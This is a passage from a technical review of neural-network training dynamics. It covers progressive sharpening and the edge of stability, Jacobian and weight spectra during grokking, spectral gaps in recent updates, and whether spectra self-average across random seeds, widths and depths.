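For $\eta=0.08$ the curvature limit is 25. At a curvature of 24, each step multiplies $x$ by $-0.92$, so $x$ changes sign at every step but shrinks in magnitude. At 26, each step multiplies $x$ by $-1.08$, and its magnitude grows about 47-fold in 50 steps.

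A network's loss is not quadratic, and its sharpness (the top Hessian eigenvalue) changes during training. Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that sharpness typically rises under full-batch gradient descent, which they called progressive sharpening. It stops rising at about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then oscillates around that value while the loss keeps falling unevenly. This phase is known as the edge of stability. Damian and colleagues (2023) explained why training does not diverge there. If the weights oscillate with amplitude $x$ along the sharpest direction, the loss contains an extra term $\frac12Sx^2$, where $S$ is the sharpness. Gradient steps then also lower $S$, and this effect grows with $x^2$.

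Gradient descent on a quadratic switches from converging to diverging when the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. During training, the sharpness approaches this threshold gradually. The effect does not become more abrupt with size either, because wide networks show less progressive sharpening than narrow ones.

Everything above concerns the Hessian. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey, 2023) connects the Hessian to the end-to-end Jacobian in three steps.

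1. The outlying eigenvalues of the Hessian closely follow those of the Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that contains only first derivatives of the network.
2. The Gauss–Newton matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as
$$C\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{L} A_l\,P_lP_l^\top A_l^\top\Big)C .$$
Here $A_l$ is the Jacobian of all the layers above layer $l$, $P_l$ is the derivative of layer $l$'s output with respect to its own weights, and $C$ is the square root of the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs.
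3. Larger Jacobians in the upper layers make the terms of this sum larger. So a growing Jacobian should raise the sharpness, and a limit on the sharpness should hold the Jacobian down.

The last step is a conjecture, which they call an ansatz and do not expect to hold in all conditions. It would explain progressive sharpening, because fitting the data forces the Jacobian to grow. If two inputs lie a distance $d$ apart and their outputs have to differ by $D$, the Jacobian's largest singular value must be at least $D/d$ somewhere on the line between the inputs.

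MacDonald and colleagues tracked the largest singular value of the Jacobian and the sharpness in VGG11, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.08. They varied label smoothing, which moves the target outputs closer together. More smoothing reduced the growth of both quantities. Since the targets can affect each quantity directly, this result does not establish that a change in one causes a change in the other.

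The formula also implies that the Jacobian can grow without the sharpness growing. The sum contains the Jacobians of every layer except the first, so in a linear model $f=wx$, which has only one layer, the curvature of the squared error is $x^2$ however large the Jacobian $w$ becomes. The factors $P_l$ can also offset a larger Jacobian. Let $f=w_2w_1x$ fit a target of 1 with $w_1=w_2$. At $x=1$ the Jacobian $w_2w_1$ is 1 and the sharpness $x^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ is 2. At $x=0.1$ fitting the target requires a Jacobian of 10, but the sharpness falls to 0.2. MacDonald and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in their networks. Scaling the inputs closer together made the Jacobian grow faster but did not necessarily add to the sharpening.

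The factor $C$ matters most for the cross-entropy loss, where it vanishes as the predicted probabilities approach zero and one. An 18-layer residual network trained without weight decay ended with almost no sharpness and a relatively large Jacobian norm. The Jacobian therefore need not level off when the sharpness levels off at $2/\eta$. A sharpness curve is weak evidence about the Jacobian's largest singular value and almost no evidence about the others.

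### Grokking and the rank of the weights

Some networks fit their training data early but fail on new data for a long time, until test accuracy suddenly climbs. This delayed generalisation is called grokking and is best known from small networks that learn modular arithmetic. Yunis and others found that the effective rank of the weight matrices falls around the time test accuracy climbs. In one of Yunis's settings, this happened even without weight decay. These findings don't establish whether the fall in rank causes the rise in accuracy.

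In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and a fully connected network with 128 hidden neurons to compute $(a+b) \bmod 97$. They defined the onset of grokking as the first step with 95% test accuracy, and computed effective rank from the singular values, not their squares. As controls, they used runs that memorised the training data but never generalised.

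In the fully connected network, the effective rank of the first layer rose slightly during memorisation, from 114.6 to about 116, and stayed near its maximum through the onset at about step 12,600. It did not begin to fall clearly until about step 19,000, and reached 104 by step 100,000. The fall came from the growth of the leading singular values, which weight decay restrains. It was 15% without weight decay and 0.5% with ten times the usual amount, so weight decay did not cause it.

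The transformer behaved differently. It memorised its training data within 250 steps, and the effective rank of the weights entering its fully connected block fell early, to about 60% of its initial value. Weight decay explains this first fall, because it multiplies the weights by 0.999 at every step and so leaves only 2% of the random initial matrix by step 4,000. A second fall began about 1,900 steps before the onset, when test accuracy had already reached 34% on average, and was steepest about 900 steps after the onset. Across 29 runs, the onset ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000 and had a correlation of 0.99 with the time of the steepest fall. From step 4,000 on, the effective rank fell by 60% in the runs that generalised and by 15–23% in those that did not.

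In both networks, then, the fall linked to generalisation begins after test accuracy has started to rise. To test for causation directly, Mehendale and Chopra capped the rank of a weight matrix by writing it as a product $AB$ with a narrow middle dimension. Their comparison runs used the same product at full rank, since writing a matrix as a product changes training by itself. In the fully connected network it made grokking seven to eight times faster with no limit on the rank at all. Against this control, low rank did not help:

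| Capped matrix in the transformer | Rank limit | Runs that grokked | Mean onset (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights of the fully connected block | 128 (no limit) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| Embedding | 128 (no limit) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |

The final network needs only about 13 directions of the input weights and 8 of the embedding, so even the rank limit of 16 allowed the solution. With five runs per setting and standard deviations of several thousand steps, the experiment could have missed a modest speed-up, but it does rule out the idea that low rank alone quickly produces generalisation.

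By contrast, the participation ratio of the hidden activations' covariance always fell before test accuracy jumped in the fully connected networks and transformers that Kazanskii (2026) studied in *How to Tame Grokking*. Penalizing variance outside a chosen number of leading directions made grokking up to 52 times faster. On modular addition, the penalty moved the average onset from about step 362,000 to about step 7,000.

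The timing in the ordinary runs makes it hard to see the collapse in dimension as the trigger for generalisation. By Kazanskii's criterion, a fall to half the initial value, the dimension collapsed between steps 15,000 and 25,000, but generalisation followed only at steps 250,000 to 500,000. A network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations overall, so the speed-up may come partly from their smaller size. Limits of 16 to 64 dimensions worked well, but limits of 8 or fewer gave slower, more variable results.

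The results of the two intervention studies may conflict less than they seem to. Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of the weights from the first step. Kazanskii switched on the penalty at step 2,000, and grokking was much slower and less reliable when the penalty started at step 500 or 1,000 instead. In both studies, a constraint imposed before the network has formed useful features seems to hinder learning.

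Effective rank measured at the jump is also a poor predictor of its final value. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the embedding keeps compressing for tens of thousands of steps after the network has generalised. At the jump, the embedding's effective rank was 3 to 5 times its final value in a fully connected network and 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer.

### How abrupt grokking is

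In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, average test accuracy rose from 16% to above 95% over about 3,000 steps. The rise lasted between 14% and 46% as long as the time to the onset, so it was only moderately fast.

Whether the transition becomes sharper in larger networks is largely untested. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, compared eight networks with 81 to 2,001 parameters on the exclusive-or task. Wang let large gradients spread artificially between neighbouring parameters on a random graph and measured an exponent describing how the largest cascade grows with network size. The exponent rose continuously from 0.90 before the jump in accuracy to 1.20 after it. The task has only four inputs, all used for both training and testing, so the experiment could not show delayed generalisation. The jump came between epochs 12 and 134, depending on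 the network, but Wang does not show that it became narrower in larger networks.

The best evidence for a singular change comes from deep linear networks, where the end-to-end Jacobian itself changes abruptly. Ersoy and Wiesner proposed that grokking is an escape from a state that weight decay makes locally stable. In addition to the trapped networks described earlier, they started a three-layer network at rank one with only 25 training examples. Training error levelled off below test error for about 1,500 epochs. Then the Jacobian's rank rose to two and test error dropped sharply. Generalisation here came with a rise in rank, whereas in the arithmetic tasks it came with compression.

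If batch noise drives the escape over a barrier, the logarithm of the waiting time should grow linearly with batch size divided by learning rate, and it did ($R^2=0.991$). But the slope implied a barrier of 0.15, about fifty times the 0.003 they calculated along the easiest path. They attribute the difference to the other directions in the 170-dimensional parameter space. A larger limitation is that they deliberately placed the network in the trap, because networks with random initial weights did not get stuck.

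In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari reports a sudden change that looks more like an escape from a saddle point. A small transformer learned to predict line breaks through low-rank updates to its attention weights, while the loss briefly had negative curvature. Smaller initial weights slowed the change, just as they lengthen the plateaus in the training of linear networks.

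### Gaps between the directions of recent updates

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) looks for transitions in the optimiser's path using a matrix whose rows are the last $W$ parameter updates. Because $W$ is about 10, this matrix has only about ten singular values, even though the number of parameters $p$ can be $10^8$. According to Xu, learning changes abruptly when a gap opens or closes between the largest two or three singular values and the rest. On this account, the BBP threshold plays no role, because every singular value lies far above it.

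The claim does not contradict the results on outliers in a single layer's accumulated weights, because it is not about a Jacobian or a weight matrix. Xu also expects the threshold to matter at much smaller parameter counts.

The argument against the threshold fails even for a window of updates. If the noise in each entry has standard deviation $\nu$, a signal becomes detectable once its strength exceeds the threshold $\nu\,(p(W-1))^{1/4}$. Xu finds that the observed singular values are 9 to 300 times this threshold. But the observed values include the noise, and pure noise already has singular values near $\nu\sqrt p$, which is 65 times the threshold for $p=1.6\times10^8$ and $W=10$. Ratios between 9 and 300 therefore do not establish that there is any signal.

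Gaps between singular values can also arise without a signal. If consecutive updates are independent gradient noise smoothed by the usual momentum of 0.9, the first singular value in a window of ten updates is about 2.2 times the second, and the second is about 1.7 times the third. The largest ratios that Xu reports are about 1.8 in a model with 51 million parameters and 1.1 in GPT-2. Attributing these gaps to structure in the task would require a comparison with smoothed noise.

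The main empirical support is that the gap changed before grokking in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay, against 1 of 24 without. The pattern was consistent across six families of models, but weight decay may cause both the change in the gap and the grokking. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, for instance, runs with weaker weight decay memorised without generalising. A better control is a run that has weight decay and still fails to generalise. Mehendale and Chopra used such controls to test another proposed warning sign, the periodicity of the learned weights, and found that it rose before grokking began but also rose in every network that never grokked.

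### Studies that track the Jacobian itself

Few studies follow the singular values of a Jacobian closely through training. Pennington and colleagues tracked them in deep tanh networks, and Haas and colleagues tracked the largest one in a small network with fixed gates. For large language models, the three OLMo checkpoints are too far apart to tell a jump from a slow decline.

*A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* (2025) plots the first four singular values of an 18-layer residual network, which gradually separated during training on images of fruit. In the paper's example of a strongly separated spectrum, the largest singular value is 30.0 and the second is 8.6, so the largest accounts for 82% of the sum of squares. *Neural Expansion* (2026) finds a similar trend in the Jacobian from the input to the penultimate layer. Training shrank the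 small singular values further, while the large ones could grow. The paper notes that nobody has proved that individual singular values must decay in this way.

Mehendale and Chopra cite *Geometric compression in grokking* (Lei and Xu, 2026), which tracks a transformer's Jacobian during grokking and describes a construction stage followed by a compression stage. This order agrees with the timing of changes in the weight spectra.

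In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) argue that a change in the Jacobian causes grokking. They trained ReLU networks on MNIST and measured the square of the Jacobian's largest singular value as a share of the sum of all its squared singular values, averaged over the training images. Under weight decay this share moved towards one, so the Jacobian at each image approached rank one.

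A limit on the Jacobian's size is enough to favour this outcome. In a ReLU network without biases, the output at $x$ is $Jx$. Replacing $J$ by

$$\frac{J\,xx^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

leaves that output unchanged and cannot increase the sum of squared singular values. The new matrix has rank one, and its rows are multiples of the input. Walker and colleagues prove that the best network under a bound on the Jacobian norm at the training points has this form, which they call Jacobian alignment. Adding the norm to the loss as a penalty made networks grok much sooner.

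The penalty both shrinks the Jacobian and aligns it, so the speed-up does not show which effect matters. One of their experiments rules out a falling rank as a general cause of grokking. A two-layer network with 2,048 hidden neurons grokked a version of the exclusive-or task with 40,000-dimensional inputs. The network had a single output, so its Jacobian was a single row with at most one non-zero singular value, and only that row's length and direction could change.

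## Self-averaging during training as networks grow

Before training, most spectral averages become the same for every seed as width grows at fixed depth. Training can shrink or amplify the differences that remain at finite width, because every update depends on the random weights already in place. Which of these happens depends on how the output, the learning rate and the depth scale with the width $N$. Even if a singular value is the same for all seeds at each width, it can still vary with width.

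### Weights that barely move

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, write the output of a network as

$$f = \frac{1}{\gamma N}\, w\cdot\phi(h^L)$$

and multiply the learning rate by $\gamma^2N$. Each training example then adds a rank-one term to every hidden weight matrix. In units where the initial singular values lie between 0 and 2, the singular value of this term is of order $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ stays fixed as $N$ grows, the network learns features. The conventional scaling behind the neural tangent kernel corresponds to $\gamma\sim1/\sqrt N$ and leads to the lazy regime.

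Adding a matrix of norm $\epsilon$ changes each singular value by at most $\epsilon$. At width $N = 10{,}000$ under NTK scaling, an update of norm $1/\sqrt N$ therefore changes each singular value of a hidden weight matrix by at most 0.01. Pre-activations change by about as much, so only gates very close to switching can switch. These gates are a fraction of order $1/\sqrt N$ of the total, and by the interlacing bound they shift the cumulative spectrum of the layer-wise Jacobian by a similar amount. So at fixed depth and training time, the spectra of the hidden layers' Jacobians keep their initial distributions, which are the same for every seed.

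The Jacobian from the input to a few outputs behaves differently. The network still fits its data, so many tiny weight changes must add up to a change of order one in this Jacobian. Kim and Yang (2024), in *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network*, study it for networks with one output. They prove that its entries at initialisation converge to Gaussian variables, so it stays random at infinite width. For ordinary training on one example $x_1$ with target $y$, differentiating the lazy solution with respect to the input gives

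$$J_t(x) = J_0(x)+\frac{\nabla_x K(x,x_1)}{K(x_1,x_1)}\big(1-e^{-K(x_1,x_1)t}\big)\big(y-f_0(x_1)\big).$$

The kernel $K$ is deterministic, but $J_0$ and the initial output $f_0$ differ between seeds, so $J_t$ also differs. The only non-zero singular value of $J_t$ is its length. With $d$ inputs, the squared length at initialisation varies by roughly $\sqrt{2/d}$ of its mean, which is 45% for ten inputs and 5% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

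Kim and Yang prove a theorem about training with a penalty on the Jacobian at the training inputs. As the width grows, the kernel for this objective becomes deterministic and stays constant during training, provided the activation function is smooth and the limiting kernel has full rank. Under their equation, the Jacobian at every training input then goes to zero, whatever the random seed. At other inputs, the Jacobian can keep some of its randomness from initialization.

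At finite width, the lazy kernel is constant in time but differs between seeds. Suppose it has a single eigenvalue with mean $\lambda$ and variance $\kappa/N$. The training error is $ye^{-Kt}$, so its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\kappa}{N}\,y^2t^2e^{-2\lambda t}.$$

The variance peaks at $t=1/\lambda$ and then falls to zero as the networks from all seeds fit the data, but relative to the squared error it is $\kappa t^2/N$, which keeps growing. The error is therefore self-averaging at a fixed training time, but not if the training time grows like $\sqrt N$. Bordelon and Pehlevan derived the general version of this variance formula, and it matched an ensemble of 500 two-layer ReLU networks of width 100.

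### Feature learning at fixed depth

When $\gamma$ stays fixed, the updates are large enough to change the features and produce outliers. Dynamical mean-field theory describes this regime for a fixed depth and number of steps. For a square hidden layer with unit initial variance and one training example per step, the method works as follows.

1. Reduce the influence of one layer on the next to averages over neurons, namely the correlations and responses from the outlier condition. For the activations at training steps $t$ and $s$, these are $C(t,s)=\frac1N\phi(t)\cdot\phi(s)$ and the response $R(t,s)$ at step $t$ to noise that entered at step $s$.
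2. Hold these averages fixed. Each neuron in the next layer then follows the same random process,
$$h(t)=u(t)+\sum_{s<t}\big[C(t,s)+R(t,s)\big]\,g(s),$$
where $u$ is Gaussian with covariance $C$ and $g(s)$ is the neuron's own error signal, including the step size. The $C$ term comes from the weight updates. The $R$ term appears because the initial weights have already influenced the activations through earlier backward passes.
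3. Treat the $N$ neurons as independent samples of this process. By the law of large numbers, averages over them approach expected values.
4. Require these expected values to equal the averages held fixed in step 2. Each training step depends only on earlier ones, so one can solve the equations forwards in time.

At width $N$, Bordelon and Pehlevan write the probability density of the correlations and responses, which are averages over neurons, as proportional to $e^{N S}$, where the function $S$ does not depend on $N$. As $N$ grows, the density concentrates around the maximum of $S$, with fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt N$. The correlations and responses therefore become deterministic, although each neuron stays random.

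A two-layer linear network trained on one input of unit length shows this in a few lines. Let $a$ hold the hidden activations and $w$ the output weights, both with $N$ standard Gaussian entries, and let

$$s=\frac{w\cdot a}{N},\qquad K=\frac{\|w\|^2+\|a\|^2}{N}.$$

For a fixed input dimension and large $N$, the only singular value of the end-to-end Jacobian approaches $|s|$. Gradient flow towards a target $s^*$ gives $\dot s=K(s^*-s)$ and $\dot K=4s(s^*-s)$, so $K^2-4s^2$ is constant. At infinite width $K$ starts at 2 and $s$ at 0, and

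$$\dot s = 2\sqrt{1+s^2}\,(s^*-s)$$

for every seed. This is the equation for unbalanced layers in the section on linear networks, with $\lambda=2$. At width 1,000, the starting values of $s$ and $K$ vary between seeds by about 0.03 and 0.06. With a target of 1, $s$ gets halfway at time 0.33 and varies by about 0.02 at that moment.

The same reasoning applies to deeper networks with fixed numbers of inputs and outputs. Each entry of the end-to-end Jacobian is then an average over neurons, so the whole matrix should become deterministic. In the lazy regime, the Jacobian stays random because the output layer divides by $\sqrt N$ instead of $N$.

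The theory implies that the share of open gates in a hidden layer, at a given input and step, is the same for every seed. At width 1,024 with half the gates open, this share varies by about 1.6 percentage points. The neurons with open gates still differ between seeds.

Training can change the gates, so the bulk of the layer-wise Jacobian spectrum can move even though the bulk of the weight spectrum stays in place. Up to any step, training has used the initial weight matrix only through its products with a fixed number of vectors. In all other directions, the matrix remains independent Gaussian noise. The Jacobian should therefore have the same bulk spectrum as the trained gates times an independent Gaussian matrix. If training lowers the share of open ReLU gates from 50% to 40%, the layer's contribution to the relative variance of the squared singular values rises from 2 to 2.5. This is an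 inference from the structure of the theory, and it applies to the distribution of singular values, not to the largest one.

Outliers in the weight matrix satisfy the determinant condition of Lauditi and colleagues, which depends on the correlations and responses. The outliers' positions and escape times therefore become deterministic too.

### How large the finite-width corrections are

In 1,000 two-layer tanh networks of width 256, each trained on a single example, the variance across random seeds closely matched the theory. The variance of the training error rose and then fell to zero. The variance of the NTK also rose at first, but ended at a lower value. The variance of the prediction on a new input grew during training and then levelled off, at a lower value in networks that learned more features. The variance from sampling a finite number of neurons increases with feature learning,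 so Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute the lower variance to the way fluctuations at different times influence each other.

Fluctuations accumulate with depth. In a four-layer linear network, the variance of the activation kernels grew from layer to layer, and stronger feature learning widened the gap between layers. But feature learning increased the mean of the NTK even more, so the final relative variance still fell.

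More training data makes the corrections larger. With $P$ examples, each prediction has its own fluctuation of order $1/\sqrt N$, and the total squared training error gains a term of order $P/N$. The expansion fails once $P$ is comparable to $N$, as it usually is in practice. The full calculation also takes a lot of computation, because $T$ training steps require inverting a matrix with on the order of $T^4P^4$ entries, or $10^{12}$ for 10 examples and 100 steps.

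Networks trained from different seeds still agree when the step size is large. In two-layer networks of width 500 trained at the edge of stability, the kernel oscillated around $2/\eta$, as the infinite-width equations predict, and its variance between seeds could fall during training.

On CIFAR-10, width changed the average behaviour of networks as well as the spread between them. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained eight six-layer convolutional networks at each width. Narrow networks learned more slowly even after the outputs of all eight were averaged, so seed noise did not explain the delay. The ensemble's fitted rate of learning differed from its wide limit by an amount proportional to $1/N$ in wide networks, with further corrections visible below about 100 channels. Two narrow networks could therefore have similar outputs at a given step but still differ from a wide one.

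### Comparing outliers across widths

Lauditi and colleagues made such a comparison for weight spectra. They trained residual networks with 256 to 2,048 channels on CIFAR-10 under μP and compared the same convolution at the same stages of training. The outliers followed similar paths at all widths. Because networks of different widths start from different random weights, this agreement also suggests that the outliers vary little between seeds, although the experiment did not measure that directly.

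Deep linear networks allowed an exact comparison of two scalings, in a limit where width, input dimension and amount of data grow in proportion. The escape times and later growth of the outliers depended very little on width under μP, but strongly under NTK scaling. Under NTK scaling, quadrupling the width halves each update relative to the bulk, so an outlier needs more steps to escape, and it never escapes if the network fits the data first. Even with this dependence on width, runs from different seeds can still give similar results at every width.

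The same calculation gives the largest eigenvalue of the NTK, which limits the stable learning rate. Under μP, both this eigenvalue and the largest stable learning rate were nearly independent of width after the outlier had escaped. Lauditi and colleagues suggest that this explains why a learning rate tuned on a narrow network often works on a wide one. These results concern weight matrices and the NTK, so they do not establish that the Jacobian's outliers are equally stable across widths.

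### Depth limits with skip connections

When depth grows as well, a residual network needs a factor that shrinks each branch. The right factor depends on how contributions from different blocks add up. Random contributions from $L$ blocks partly cancel, so their sum grows like $\sqrt L$, but learned contributions can all point the same way, which makes their sum grow like $L$.

With a branch factor of $1/\sqrt L$, the random initial weights have an effect of order one on the output. Learned changes add up to order one if each block's weights change by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt L$, or 10% at a hundred blocks. Depth-μP uses this scaling, which still has a limit during training but makes each block respond almost linearly to its own weight changes. With a factor of $1/L$, as in CompleteP, a block's weights can change by a fraction of order one. According to *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*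 (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026), experiments with CompleteP suggest that this scaling works better for blocks with two weight matrices, which most networks use.

Chaintron and colleagues prove convergence during training for the $1/L$ scaling. Their networks have $L$ blocks, $M$ hidden neurons per block and an embedding dimension $D$, which is the length of the vector that the skip connections carry. After a fixed number of steps, the outputs and hidden states differ from their limits by at most a constant times

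$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac{D}{LM}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt D}$$

with high probability. The term $1/L$ is the error of replacing discrete layers by continuous depth. The term $\sqrt{D/(LM)}$ comes from averaging over all $LM$ hidden neurons in the network, and $1/\sqrt D$ comes from averaging over the coordinates of the embedding. The outputs become deterministic, while the coordinates of a hidden state become independent samples of one random process, as in the fixed-depth theory.

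The theorem lets depth and width grow at different rates, provided that $D$ and $\log L$ stay below a constant times $M$. When $M$ and $D$ are proportional, the order of the limits does not matter. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* establishes a similar result for the outputs of linear residual networks. Chaintron and colleagues believe the essential condition is $D/(LM)\to0$. In their experiments, the training dynamics had a different limit when this ratio stayed positive.

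At the best shape, the bound falls as the inverse sixth root of the parameter count, so halving it takes 64 times as many parameters. Chaintron and colleagues tested the rates on 50-block tanh networks trained for 15 steps on ten random examples. Their fitted curves imply an error of about 0.17 in the hidden states at $M=D=400$, but only 0.045 in the outputs. They conjecture that the outputs converge faster because random errors in the hidden states mostly average out in the last layer.

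With the $1/L$ scaling, unit scales and slopes of one, the Jacobian of the blocks at initialisation, $(I+R_L)\cdots(I+R_1)$, moves a fixed unit vector by about $\sqrt{D/(LM)}$. This is 0.09 for 32 blocks and $M=4D$, so the network starts close to isometry for every seed. Suppose training then adds the same term $\frac aL vv^\top$ to each residual Jacobian. The singular value along $v$ becomes about $(1+a/L)^L$, which for $a=1$ is 2.68 at 32 blocks and tends to 2.72 as depth grows. The effect of the initial noise therefore vanishes with depth, but a learned direction shared across blocks can still change the spectrum. The convergence theorem makes this plausible but does not cover the full $D\times D$ Jacobian.

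### Deep networks without skip connections

Without skip connections, the fluctuations of order $L/N$ described earlier are already present when training starts. Combette and colleagues show that they affect the NTK as well as the correlations between inputs. In the lazy regime the kernel never changes, so these fluctuations cause differences in learning speed that persist throughout training. If the kernel's eigenvalue is 20% above its mean for one seed and 20% below for another, the two networks' errors are 0.30 and 0.45 when the average kernel would give 0.37. Orthogonal initial weights remove the leading part of this variation too.

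This account is incomplete when $L/N$ is not small, because the kernel then changes during training. Combette and colleagues avoid the problem by sending the width to infinity before the depth, and Bordelon and Pehlevan keep the depth fixed. Neither theory determines whether training at a fixed ratio $L/N$ reduces or enlarges the initial differences in the spectrum.

### When a small random start sets the timing

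Self-averaging can fail during training even if the equations of motion are deterministic. For example, in the balanced two-layer network from the section on linear networks, with a target of 1, a singular value follows a logistic curve whose timing depends on the logarithm of its starting value. Doubling the starting value moves the curve earlier by $\frac12\log2\approx0.35$, while the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2. If one seed starts at twice the value of another, the second is at 0.33 when the first reaches 0.5. If the first starts at ten times the value of the second, the second is at 0.09 at that point. With three layers, doubling a starting value of 0.001 moves the curve earlier by 2.1, slightly longer than the 2.0 that the whole rise takes. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not come from an experiment.

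This problem need not arise when the initial weights are of order one. In the wide network with $\dot s=2\sqrt{1+s^2}\,(s^*-s)$, the singular value starts near zero but immediately moves at speed $2s^*$ because both layers are already large, so there is no plateau to prolong. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* similarly finds that escape depends on how many layers start small, not on the total depth.

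Small initial weights alone do not make the timing vary between seeds either. If all weights in the same wide network start at scale $\alpha$, early growth follows $s\approx\frac12\alpha^2e^{2s^*t}$. The prefactor is an average over neurons, and its relative variance is $2/N$, so a smaller $\alpha$ delays all seeds by almost the same time. The timing varies between seeds when the start depends on only a few random numbers, whose relative spread does not shrink as the network grows.

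Networks with few hidden neurons and many inputs meet this condition. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, train a network with $p$ hidden neurons to imitate one with $p^*$, using quadratic activation functions and $N$ inputs. The overlaps between the two networks' weight vectors start at about $1/\sqrt N$ and grow exponentially. For a single overlap $g/\sqrt N$ with $g$ Gaussian, the escape time is proportional to

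$$\tfrac12\log N-\log|g| ,$$

up to a constant. The standard deviation of $\log|g|$ is 1.11 whatever the value of $N$. Relative to $\frac12\log N$, it falls only from 24% at $N=10^4$ to 12% at $N=10^8$. The escape time is thus very slowly self-averaging, but the spectrum at a fixed time during the escape is not self-averaging at all.

The random order of the data was not the cause, since ten simulations with $N=10^4$ and the same initial overlaps closely followed the deterministic equations. *Self-Averaging and On-line Learning* proves that such averages become deterministic under certain conditions, including a bound on the average size of the updates.

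After the transition, different seeds again give matching spectra in this model. Bocchi and colleagues find that each network converges to the perfect solution nearest its starting point. These solutions differ by rotations among the hidden neurons, so the weight matrices have the same singular values but different singular vectors. The end-to-end Jacobian is also the same, because it depends only on the function learned.

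Initial randomness also persists in other models. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, solved the equations for a network with two hidden neurons from 100 random starts. The trajectories still varied at $N=10^7$, and the plateau was slightly longer than at $N=10^5$. Larger networks start closer to a symmetric point at which the two neurons cannot specialise. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) finds that the time to break such a symmetry grows with the logarithm of the input dimension, while the later descent takes nearly constant time. *Finite size effects and loss of self-averageness in the relaxational dynamics* (2021) reports a related effect in a disordered magnet. When the magnet starts near a stationary point of its energy, the time it takes to escape grows with the size of the system.

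Training runs with different random seeds can even end at different solutions. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) gives examples in which training from random weights reaches a suboptimal solution with a probability that stays above zero as the dimension grows. Widening the second layer sends this probability to zero.

The spread in transition times between seeds differs widely across published measurements. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), a transition that the paper attributes to saddle escape took $10{,}867\pm3{,}349$ steps, a spread of 31% over only three seeds. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) repeated ten grokking configurations with five seeds each and found a median spread of 8%. The largest spread, 18%, occurred close to the settings where grokking stops happening. A median over ten configurations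 does not show whether the spread shrinks with width.

Differences in onset time between runs affect the spectrum more when they are large relative to the length of the transition. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the onset of grokking varied between runs by several times the length of the transition. At step 12,000, some runs had generalised and others had not, and the effective rank of the weights differed between the two groups.

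*A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) proposes that learning is strongest at the boundary between self-averaging and its failure. The logistic example offers a simpler reason why strong learning and a loss of self-averaging could coincide. If the seeds follow the same curve with a delay $\delta t$, their singular values differ by about $\dot s\,\delta t$, so they differ most when learning is fastest.

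### Longer training, many outputs and other optimisers

The theorems for nonlinear networks hold the number of training steps fixed as the network grows, so they don't cover plateaus that lengthen with network size. The constants in the bound of Chaintron and colleagues also grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps and examples. Lauditi and colleagues' theory for nonlinear networks assumes that the width far exceeds the number of examples seen, but they trained their language models on at least 2.6 million tokens per neuron in a layer. The CIFAR-10 runs also violated this assumption and still had a stable bulk, so the bulk can be stable even when the theory's assumption fails.

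With many outputs, the one-step calculation of Lauditi and colleagues for linear networks still gives a deterministic weight spectrum in the limit. In the two-layer case with unlimited data, the relative correction to its largest eigenvalue is

$$\frac1\nu\left(\sqrt\chi+\frac{\chi}{\gamma_0^2(1+\sqrt\chi)}\right),$$

where $\nu$ and $\chi$ are the width and the number of outputs divided by the input dimension, and $\gamma_0$ sets the strength of feature learning. For $\chi=\gamma_0=1$ and a width of ten times the input dimension, the correction is 15%.

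Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately. The update from a batch of $B$ examples can therefore have rank greater than $B$, so the argument for a fixed bulk does not carry over directly. Chaintron and colleagues expect their proof to extend to other gradient-based optimisers. The proof also applies formally to attention, but only if the query and key vectors, which determine how strongly tokens attend to each other, keep a bounded dimension as the network grows.

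Convergence of outputs and kernels does not by itself imply convergence of a hidden Jacobian's spectrum, because these quantities involve a fixed number of vectors while the spectrum depends on all $N$ directions. At fixed depth there is a plausible way to close this gap. For a random vector $v$ with independent standard Gaussian entries,

$$\frac1N\,v^\top(J^\top J)^k v$$

is close to the moment $m_k$ when the largest singular value stays bounded. Computing it takes a fixed number of multiplications by trained weights and gates, the same operations that mean-field theory already follows. If the theory extends to these extra multiplications, every moment becomes deterministic, and so does the bulk. The largest singular value would need a separate argument, as it did before training.
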